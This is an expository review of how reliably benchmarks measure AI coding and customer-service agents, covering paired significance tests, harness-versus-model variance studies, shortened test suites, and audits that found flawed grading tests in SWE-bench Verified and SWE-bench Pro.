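The team averages consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but keeps safety separate, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous error. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team left out 24 other airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors.

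Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from trial to trial but in a different order, and often failed tasks that they had solved before. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but some lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Their discrimination, or how well their confidence separated the tasks they solved from those they failed, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

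Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. An agent that solves everything is also consistent, but they note that this makes a separate measure unnecessary only near perfect accuracy. Their argument is convincing for consistency, as the two 80% agents illustrate. The finding of slow progress is less secure because it rests on one harness per benchmark, and 26 tasks are few for tracking small changes. The researchers also point out that consistency is not always desirable, for example in an agent that suggests ideas.

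### Comparing two runs task by task

When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them on each task instead of comparing only their totals. Some tasks are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and this paired comparison removes that shared variation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on a question-answering leaderboard and found that an unpaired comparison typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one to detect the same difference.

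*McNemar's test* is the standard paired test for pass/fail results. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first model solved and c the number that only the second solved. Tasks that both models solved or both failed don't show which model is better, so the test ignores them. If the models were equally good, each of the remaining b + c tasks would be equally likely to favour either model, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability that b + c fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results.

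Of the two models that scored 62 and 58 on 100 tasks, the first might have solved 14 tasks that the second failed and failed 10 that the second solved. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 54% of the time. Even in the most favourable case, where the first solved everything the second did and four more tasks, the figure is 12.5%, so a four-task lead from one run each can't meet the usual 5% threshold. The smallest lead that can is six tasks, and only if the second model solved no task that the first failed.

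A margin of error gives a quicker check. Let d be the share of n tasks on which two runs disagree. When the scores are close, the variance of their difference is approximately d/n, so the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(d/n)

With disagreement on 13% of tasks, the margin is about 10.5 points for the 45 tasks in Liu and Han's hard set and 3.4 points for the 445 in their easier set. Ten times as many tasks make the margin only about three times smaller. The formula is rough when there is disagreement on only a few tasks. Switching off reasoning lowered the score on the hard set by 11 points, slightly more than the margin, but that is a drop of only five tasks, which is too small to be significant under McNemar's test.

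Planning a test requires a larger figure than the margin, because a real difference equal to the margin would pass the threshold in only about half of experiments. To find the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time, an evaluator replaces 1.96 with 2.80, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. The result is called the *minimum detectable effect*. At 13% disagreement, it is about 15 points for 45 tasks and 4.8 for 445. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect limits on their authority, publishes this figure for its 45 paired scenarios. If two results disagree on ten of them, the minimum detectable effect is about 18.5 points.

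Running more trials per task reduces a different kind of noise than adding more tasks does. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *prediction noise*, the variation when a model repeats the same task, from *data noise*, the variation due to which tasks of a given kind the test includes. Averaging several trials reduces only prediction noise, but this is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, so averaging can help a lot. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, two versions of a model differed by 1.7 standard errors with one trial per task, and by 3.5 after averaging over five successive training checkpoints.

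The distinction also limits what repeated runs can establish. For a run-to-run standard deviation σ and a true difference Δ, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs that each agent needs as

n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

With their median σ of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. These runs would establish which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not whether the same agent is better on other software repairs, because the formula leaves out data noise.

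### Fifteen tasks in four harnesses

Small agent studies often report differences no larger than the noise. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. Each model attempted the same 15 retail customer-service tasks once per harness, at temperature 0, with the same model playing the customer.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
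|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| React | 8 | 7 | 6 |

*Tasks solved out of 15.*

The largest harness effect is GPT-4o's fall from 10 tasks to 6, or 26.7 points. The order of the models also changes, since GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in the act harness and comes last in react. But when the team reran Sonnet in the tool-calling harness with nothing changed, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. This 13.3-point difference, from chance alone, is half the largest harness effect and two thirds of Sonnet's range across harnesses.

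McNemar's test leads to the same caution. GPT-4o solved six tasks only in the tool-calling harness and two only in react, and a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time by chance. The best evidence for a harness effect is that react came last for all three models. If harnesses made no difference and the models' results were independent, the same harness would come last for all three about one time in 16. The models shared the same tasks and simulated customer, so the true chance is higher. The researchers present the numbers as estimates and claim no significant effect. In their three-harness study, Liu and Han guard against the same problem by comparing the differences between harnesses with the differences between reruns.

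A test can also have almost no noise and still fail to detect any difference. The "double confound" in the paper's title refers to two problems with ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Its standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, which left the model almost nothing to decide. Its grader checked the form of a submission and gave invented records the same score as correct ones. On one task, seven models submitted identical data and tied.

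Grading the submissions against the true records still left the models tied, because the harness had done the same work for every model. Having the models do that work themselves separated their scores, but the old grader still gave points to records that were entirely wrong. When the models did the work and were graded against the true records, their scores on that task ranged from 0 to 1. Rerunning the original setup more times would not have revealed these differences.

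### How many tasks an evaluator can skip

Repeated runs are expensive, so companies look for tasks they can leave out. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers test each new version on 519 questions, which takes about three hours. The researchers collected 574 of these runs over 52 days, then used the earlier half to design shorter tests and the later half to check how closely each short test's score matched the full score.

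Besides random sampling, they tried three ways of using the earlier results:

- *Caching* skips questions that nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the past week and reuses the usual result.
- A *fixed subset* sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into equal groups and runs one typical question from each.
- *Adaptive testing* estimates the agent's ability after each answer and picks the next question to be as informative as possible, which in the simplest version means one it has about an even chance of passing.

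The fixed subset and the simplest adaptive test rely on a model from educational testing. In this model, run r has ability θᵣ, question i has difficulty βᵢ, and the chance of a pass is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵣ − βᵢ)). The table shows the average error in points.

| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed subset | Simple adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (19%) | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 (39%) | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
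| 300 (58%) | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

A more elaborate adaptive test, which allows for several kinds of ability, had the smallest error, at 1.03 points with 200 questions. Caching had an error of 4.62 points at a similar cost, but it still ranked the runs well, probably because reusing the usual results shifted most scores in the same direction.

Meta adopted the fixed subsets even though the best adaptive test was more accurate. With a fixed subset, developers can run all the questions in parallel and compare results on the same questions across versions. The subset also worked without adjustment for five other families of agents, with an error of 1.47 points at 200 questions. She and Lin advise recalibrating it after major changes to the agent and running the full benchmark from time to time.

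Comparing two versions involves two errors, each averaging one point. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 3.6 points. This margin excludes variation between full runs, because She and Lin measured each short test against a single full run. Errors on a fixed subset may partly cancel when both versions answer the same questions. The study did not test how often a shortened benchmark would fail to detect that a version had become worse, which a team needs to know when deciding whether to release it.

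## Whether the model or the harness explains the score

Once evaluators know how much a score varies between reruns, they can measure how much of the remaining variation comes from the model and how much from the harness. Researchers disagree about which contributes more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports an experiment in which the choice of harness produced nearly eight times as much variance as the choice of model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found that scores ranged about five times as widely across models as across harnesses.

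### The argument for the harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defends what its researchers call the Binding Constraint Thesis. It covers long tasks, which take many steps of tool use and error recovery, and models of comparable ability. Under those conditions, the researchers argue, the harness often affects the score as much as the model does, or more. Their argument has five premises:

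1. The model and the harness produce every score jointly.
2. The model remembers nothing between calls and sees only the context that the harness builds, so it can correct a mistake only if the harness returns evidence of it.
3. Success on a long task depends on *stability* (whether the agent tends to move towards its goal), *context drift* (how fast relevant information disappears from the context) and *control lag* (how many steps pass between the harness detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction). The harness controls all three.
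4. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes but does not change how the harness responds to them.
5. The leading models are close in ability, so swapping one for another changes little.

The model depends on the harness for its information, but recovery from mistakes may not depend on the harness alone. The harness passes on an error message, and the model chooses what to do next. A stronger model may try something new where a weaker one repeats the failed command. The researchers write that "no model upgrade compensates for the absence of feedback structure", but a strong model can manage with very little structure. In September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, which returns the output of each command and does little else.

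The restriction to comparable models also matters, because the closer the models are in ability, the less of the variance they can explain. People usually identify comparable models from leaderboards, whose scores already mix model and harness, as the researchers concede. They say the thesis would be refuted by an experiment on long tasks in which comparable models differ more than harnesses do.

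### Splitting the variance

An experiment of that kind needs a *factorial design*, which runs every model in every harness. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H. If the evaluator gives every combination equal weight, the variance of the scores splits exactly into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M[E_H B] + Var_H[E_M B] + interaction

The model effect, Var_M[E_H B], is the variance of the models' average scores, where each model's scores are averaged over the harnesses. The harness effect, Var_H[E_M B], is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, averaged over the models. The *interaction* is the remaining variance, which arises because some models do unusually well or badly in some harnesses.

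Suppose two models score as follows in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Mean | 56 | 54 | 55 |

Both models average 55, so the model effect is 0. The harness averages are each 1 point from 55, so the harness effect is 1² = 1. These two effects alone would predict 56 for both models in Harness 1 and 54 for both in Harness 2. Each actual score differs from its prediction by 4 points, so the interaction is 4² = 16. The three effects add up to 17, the variance of the four scores. Neither the model nor the harness matters much on average, but the combination matters a lot, since A scores 8 points higher than the other model in one harness and 8 points lower in the other.

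The researchers use "harness variance" for two different quantities. In their decomposition, it means the harness effect, which is 1 in this example. When they define their thesis, it means the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, which is 25 for A and 9 for B, or 17 on average. That average always equals the harness effect plus the interaction. The variance across models within one harness averages 16 here, and that average equals the model effect plus the interaction. The researchers report the ratio of the first average to the second, so the interaction is in both the numerator and the denominator. In the example the ratio is 17/16, which would make the model and the harness look about equally important and hide the importance of the pairing.

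### Three similar models in three different harnesses

The researchers tested their thesis with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which had nearly equal scores (44.6 to 45.4) on a public coding leaderboard. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each of three harnesses, with a limit of 50 steps. The researchers built the harnesses to differ in how they handle memory, errors and checking:

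- The *minimal* harness keeps the whole history, passes on raw error messages, and does not retry failed tools or check the agent's work.
- The *improved* harness condenses the history to about 32,000 tokens, looks up relevant earlier steps, shows fewer tools and retries failed ones.
- The *full* harness adds a check after every step, detects repeated actions and contradictions, and can return to an earlier checkpoint.

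| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

*Percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.*

The variance across harnesses averages 18.48 and the variance across models averages 2.37, which gives the ratio of 7.8. Splitting the variance in the same table into three parts gives 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for their interaction, so the harness accounts for almost 90% of the variance between these nine averages.

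The harness effect is convincing for this experiment because every model improved at each step from the minimal harness to the full one, and the two runs of each configuration never differed by more than one task. The logs also suggest how the harnesses helped. Agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke code that had worked. The checks in the full harness caught failed edits and test commands that had not tested anything.

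The evidence that the harness changes the order of the models is weaker. The order reversed in six of the nine possible comparisons of two models across two harnesses, but three of those reversals involve a lead of half a point, which is one trial in 200.

The ratio depends on what was tested, since the team picked similar models and built the harnesses to differ. The researchers say they do not expect it to be universal. All three harnesses may also have held the models back. In the three-harness study by Liu and Han, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was run in mini-swe-agent on nearly all of SWE-bench Verified and solved about 67% of the tasks, slightly more than the best of the nine configurations here. Agents in that study could take far more than the 50 steps allowed in this grid, which also capped each reply at 4,096 tokens. When tight limits lower the baseline score, a fuller harness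 has more room to raise it.

### Gaps of 34 to 48 points

The largest differences that the researchers cite come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many agents through shared testing software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 trials of 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000. HAL's software accepts any agent with a simple Python interface, runs the trials in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, and records every model call and its cost. Kapoor and colleagues used existing specialised harnesses for most benchmarks. On three benchmarks they also tried a *generalist* harness, which uses the same tools and prompts for every task.

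One of the three was SWE-bench Verified Mini, which consists of 50 randomly selected SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its specialised harness, SWE-agent, gives the model custom commands for finding and editing code. Two of HAL's model pages, *o4-mini High (April 2025)* and *o4-mini Low (April 2025)*, cover the same model at two levels of reasoning effort, and each shows a 48-point difference between harnesses.

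| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 34 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46 | 12 | 34 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54 | 6 | 48 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 50 | 2 | 48 |

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes these differences as much larger than the spread between models in either harness. HAL's leaderboard for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, contradicts that. Scores in SWE-agent range from 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning effort, so the models differ by at least 48 points too, and in the generalist harness they differ by at least 42. HAL deliberately included cheap and weak models, so these scores don't refute a thesis about comparable models, but they do invalidate one of the comparisons used to support it.

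The table also shows why a large harness effect need not change a ranking. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the harness effect is 289, the model effect is 121 and the interaction is 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by 22 points in both harnesses, so a test in either one would have identified the better model. The order of GPT-5 and o4-mini with high effort does change, but o4-mini leads by only two tasks in SWE-agent. Most scores on the page come from a single run, and scores can vary widely between runs. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% of the tasks in one run and 68% in another with the same settings.

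Differences of 34 to 48 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from comparing SWE-agent, a harness made for repairing code, with a generalist harness. SWE-agent scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. The generalist harness's disadvantage also varies by benchmark. o4-mini at high effort scored 48 points lower with the generalist harness on code repair, 38 points lower on airline customer service (compared with a tool-calling harness) and 6 points lower on scientific data analysis.

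HAL found a clearer interaction between model and harness on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test for which both harnesses were specialised. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, which controls a browser directly, and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use and GPT-5 in SeeAct scored within two points of each other, but the first cost $1,577 and the second $171.

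### Seven models with reruns for comparison

Liu and Han compared every difference between Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode with the variation across reruns. On the 45 hardest tasks, each harness had the highest pass rate for two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-swe-agent tied for highest on the seventh. Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed by 0.4 to 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for every difference included zero.

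A test with 45 tasks could easily miss a real difference between harnesses, so Liu and Han used a larger set of 445 easier tasks to estimate how big the differences could be. They compared three pairs of harnesses on each of four models. For eight of the twelve differences, the whole 90% interval lay between −5 and +5 points, which excludes a larger difference in either direction. The other four all involved OpenCode with one of the two Qwen models. The difference between Claude Code and mini-swe-agent averaged 0.2 points over the four models, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

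Runs with similar totals could still differ in which tasks the agent solved, so Liu and Han counted *flips*, tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. On the hard tasks, the median share of outcomes that flipped was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness and 26% for a change of model. No harness seemed to do reliably better on particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 tasks on which one harness passed and another failed in both of two runs. The same harness passed both times on 5 of these tasks, and the harness that passed changed on the other 7. In the same comparison between the two models, the same model passed both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

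Some pairings of model and harness showed large differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably in part because it does not continue replies that hit the length limit. With a higher limit, successful trials on the 73 tasks where this had happened rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although chance could explain the gain (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each run, while mini-swe-agent solved 21 and 20. The same two configurations were less than 2 points apart on the larger set, so OpenCode's advantage depended on the tasks as well as the model.

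A single run could have given a misleading result even with 445 tasks. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no two harnesses differed by more than 0.2 points. In the second, mini-swe-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference when that run is considered alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

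The harnesses often differed more in cost than in success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a trial in Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as one in OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, but the pass rate was not detectably higher in Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. mini-swe-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even though it has the shortest standing instructions. This was because the model took 37 more steps there than in Claude Code, and each step resent the growing history.

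Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found that harnesses differed much more in token use than in success rate. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once in each of three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses with the same model and by 4 to 10 points between models in the same harness, and chance could account for most of these differences. OpenCode, however, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

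The factor of 40 may be unreliable because the harnesses may not count tokens the same way. Goose reports only a total, while the other two also report cached tokens and separate input from output. Goose's total for Qwen is only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a harness that resends its instructions and history each time. The pass rates are also slightly uncertain, because two tables in the paper differ by up to two solved tasks per configuration, and the 8-point difference is only four tasks.

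How an agent fails may matter more to a user than a difference of a few points in its score. Vats and Golev classified most of Goose's failures as reasoning failures, in which the agent stopped without a solution. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted plausible but wrong work or reached its turn limit, while OpenCode more often ran out of time. These patterns were similar for both models.

### Why the answers differ

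The studies compared different kinds of models and harnesses. The table gives the range in points across models with the harness fixed, and across harnesses with the model fixed. Liu and Han are the source for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that tests many models and harnesses, mostly with single runs.

| Test | Models | Range across models | Harnesses | Range across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
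| The 100-task grid | 3 with similar scores | 2.5–5.0 | 3 built to differ | 8.5–13.0 |
| 50 command-line tasks | 2 | 4–10 | 3 open-source products | 2–8 |
| 445 easier SWE-bench Verified tasks | 4, from small open models to Claude Opus 5.5 | 22–27 | 3 production harnesses | 0.2–9.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 12 | 16.8 | 5 | 4.9 |

*The third row uses first runs. Its figures for Claude Opus 5.5 cover the 391 tasks completed in all three harnesses.*

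The grid was the only test in which scores ranged more widely across harnesses than across models. Its models were similar, and one of its harnesses was deliberately minimal. In the other tests, scores usually differed by less than 10 points between working harnesses, while the range across models was wider when the models were more varied.

The range of scores also tends to be wider in a group with more members. If model scores and harness scores had the same bell-shaped spread, the range across twelve models would still be about 1.4 times the range across five harnesses. The ratio in Agents' Last Exam is 3.4, so the larger number of models explains only part of the difference between the ranges.

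Shi and colleagues also compared eight models of very unequal ability, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three trials per task. They ran each model in its developer's own harness and in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any model. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they estimated that effects spanned a range of 0.451 across models and 0.087 across harnesses, a ratio of 5.2. This is good evidence that a better harness rarely makes up for a much weaker model. It provides little evidence about comparisons between two leading models, which is the case the Binding Constraint Thesis covers.

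Shi and colleagues then selected 82 difficult tasks, called Harbor-Index, and ran newer models on them once in each of two harnesses. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in OpenAI's harness Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. Three models from other developers (GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3) did slightly worse in Claude Code than in Terminus-2. An interaction would produce this pattern if a company's harness mainly suited its own models, but each of those three differences was only one or two tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude may also have scored lower in Terminus-2 partly because it lacks built-in tools for images and the web.

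The quality of the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can affect the score more than the choice of harness. Liu and Han cite Claw-SWE-bench, a coding test in which the scores of five harnesses using the same model spanned 27.4 points. One of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one, a difference of 54.3 points, or about twice the range across harnesses. They also cite a range of 23.8 points across the six harnesses in Harness-Bench. Most such figures come from single runs, so some of the range is ordinary variation between runs.

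The studies are therefore mostly compatible. A missing feature, a poor adapter or a tight limit can lower an agent's score by tens of points, and fixing the problem can matter more than choosing between similar models. Among capable harnesses that work properly with the benchmark, score differences are usually small and depend on the model. The thesis holds for the grid its researchers built, but the comparisons of production harnesses do not support it as a general rule for leading models.

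### When a harness changes the ranking

The interaction between model and harness matters for ranking models because it can change their order. A harness that raises every model's score by ten points has a large effect but leaves the order unchanged. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order depends on the harness. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that separates lasting differences between test-takers from differences due to test conditions. Their main data were 29,923 trials from HAL's nine benchmarks, including many trials added since the original HAL paper.

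The reliability of a model ranking from T tasks and K harnesses is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/T + σ²_MH/K + σ²_e/(TK))

Here σ²_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, σ²_MT and σ²_MH are the variances from the interactions of models with tasks and with harnesses, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means the ranking reflects only consistent differences between models. The formula omits the harness effect because it shifts all models equally.

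Adding tasks reduces every source of error except σ²_MH/K. If σ²_M is 9 and σ²_MH is 3, reliability with one harness cannot exceed 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75, however many tasks the evaluator adds. The limit rises to 0.86 with two harnesses and 0.92 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimated that adding unlimited similar tasks to HAL's benchmarks would raise reliability by at most 0.10, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

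They also estimated how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, where Claude and OpenAI models had scored higher with different harnesses in HAL, and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in research papers. The estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.58 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals are close but do not overlap, so the two benchmarks probably do differ, but the exact figures could be far off.

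The same leaderboard ranked complete agent systems much more reliably than models alone. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for pairs of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models. A good match between model and harness is a real advantage for a complete system, but it is a source of error when ranking models. When Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks, the data did not show that either models or harnesses varied more overall.

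Testing on more kinds of task can help rank models for agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. They estimated that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of tests. Using several benchmarks averages out advantages that a model has on only one of them, but a model that suits a harness used on every benchmark would keep its advantage.

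### Varying five settings at once

Attributing a score to the "harness" or the "model" also doesn't show which settings make the difference. Wiedmann and colleagues tested every combination of five settings on agents that had to find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that predicts how RNA molecules fold. They ran each of the 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 trials.

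On the three tasks where the specialist was better than the language model, they measured how much of the difference the agent had made up:

G = (S − B) / (R − B)

S is the agent's score, B is the score of the language model answering alone, and R is the specialist's score. G is 0 if the agent does no better than the model alone and 1 if it matches the specialist. To compare the settings, the researchers divided the range of the average G across each setting's levels by the standard deviation between repeated trials of the same configuration.

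| Setting | Levels | DNA classification | Galaxy distances | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | From no extra help to a full recipe | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | Three sizes of Qwen3.5 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | None, discarded after each step, or kept | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time | 5, 10 or 20 minutes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Instruction to verify | From none to a strict requirement | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

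Information had the largest effect on all three tasks. More information also made the agents faster, cheaper and better at predicting their own scores. Information is not clearly part of the model or the harness, since the user can supply it with each task. The ranking again depends on the levels chosen. Information ranged from no extra help to complete instructions for the task, which is about as wide a range as possible, while the model setting covered three sizes from one family. G also excludes trials that never finished, although information ranked first in at least 99% of resampled sets of trials.

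The effect of extra time also depended on model size. It helped agents of every size finish more often, but it raised the average G only for the largest model and lowered it for the small and medium ones. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents whose scores fell used the time to continue with a bad approach until they had something to submit, so trials that would have ended without an answer added poor scores to the average.

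The instruction to verify had little effect because it barely changed what the agents did. They checked their answers against reference data in 19% of trials under the weakest instruction and 22% under the strictest. In a separate test with two models, the researchers provided a tool that scored the current answer against the correct one. The share of trials with checks roughly tripled, and scores rose on every task, though each trial took longer and cost more. A real product would rarely have access to the correct answers, so these gains are an upper limit on what such a tool could do.

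When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, another company's model, the settings ranked differently, with time having the largest effect and information the second largest. Someone using the Qwen models would therefore gain most from writing better instructions, while someone using Sonnet 5 might do better to raise the time limit first.

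## What counts as success

Every score described so far depends on a grader deciding whether an attempt succeeded. A grader can reject work that completes the task, which lowers the score, or accept work that doesn't, which raises it. Rerunning the agent rarely exposes either mistake, because a faulty grader usually repeats it. Evaluators mainly grade with hidden tests, comparisons of the final state, human reviewers and other models, and each tends to miss different things.

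### Hidden tests

SWE-bench and its successors grade patches with hidden tests, as in the Astropy example. This is fast and repeatable, but developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different change that is also correct. Other tests check too little. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes coverage gaps, where the tests never run the code that the patch affects, from semantic blind spots, where they run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. One task described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is to write a new cache, a store for data that a program will need again. Its tests cover only the error cases, so they pass a cache that never saves or finds anything.

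Estimates of how many wrong patches pass vary with the method. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three repair systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect. The *SWE-ABS* team wrote extra tests for the affected code, then created plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because stronger tests can be too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the *SWE-ABS* team first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on details of the human fix.

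### Comparing the final state

Many tasks end in a changed database or file rather than a patch. In τ-bench's customer-service tasks, the grader carries out the task's listed correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. Other benchmarks compare a finished spreadsheet with a reference copy.

This kind of grader passes any agent that reaches the right final state, so it doesn't penalise unusual methods, but it also misses mistakes made along the way. For example, an agent that refunds the right order without checking the customer's identity leaves the database in the same state as one that followed the rules. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) raises this problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose work can take hundreds of steps. The grader also misses anything outside the data it compares, such as a program still running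 in the background, which also matters when evaluators restore recorded runs.

A state comparison can also be too strict if several outcomes are acceptable and the benchmark lists only one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a study that checked graders against reviews of 1,302 web-agent trials. The benchmarks' rule-based graders reported fewer successes than the reviews did.

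### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests and unclear instructions. Three engineers reviewed each task, and 500 tasks remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500, none of which its model o3 had solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

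In 49 of these, the tests enforced details that the instructions never mentioned. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In another 26, the tests checked functionality that the task didn't describe. One of those tasks came from a change that fixed three separate problems, but it describes only one.

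The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model had often failed. If the other 362 tasks were sound, 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the human fixes or task descriptions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built by the data company Scale AI.

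Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of what was left. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews then examined those 286 in parallel:

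- In the pipeline review, AI agents ran tests and explored each project's code to see whether a developer could reasonably infer a missing requirement. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- In the human review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the human fix before they saw the pipeline's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

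OpenAI put the true figure at about 30% and sorted the flaws into four kinds. Other sources supply good examples of each:

- *Overly strict tests* require one particular implementation. VentureBeat describes an agent that wrote the right logic directly into the code and failed because the tests tried to import a private helper function from the human fix.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out something that the tests require. A task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* asks for a list of installed Mac applications. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test accepts only `Sample`, and the original instructions did not mention removing the ending.
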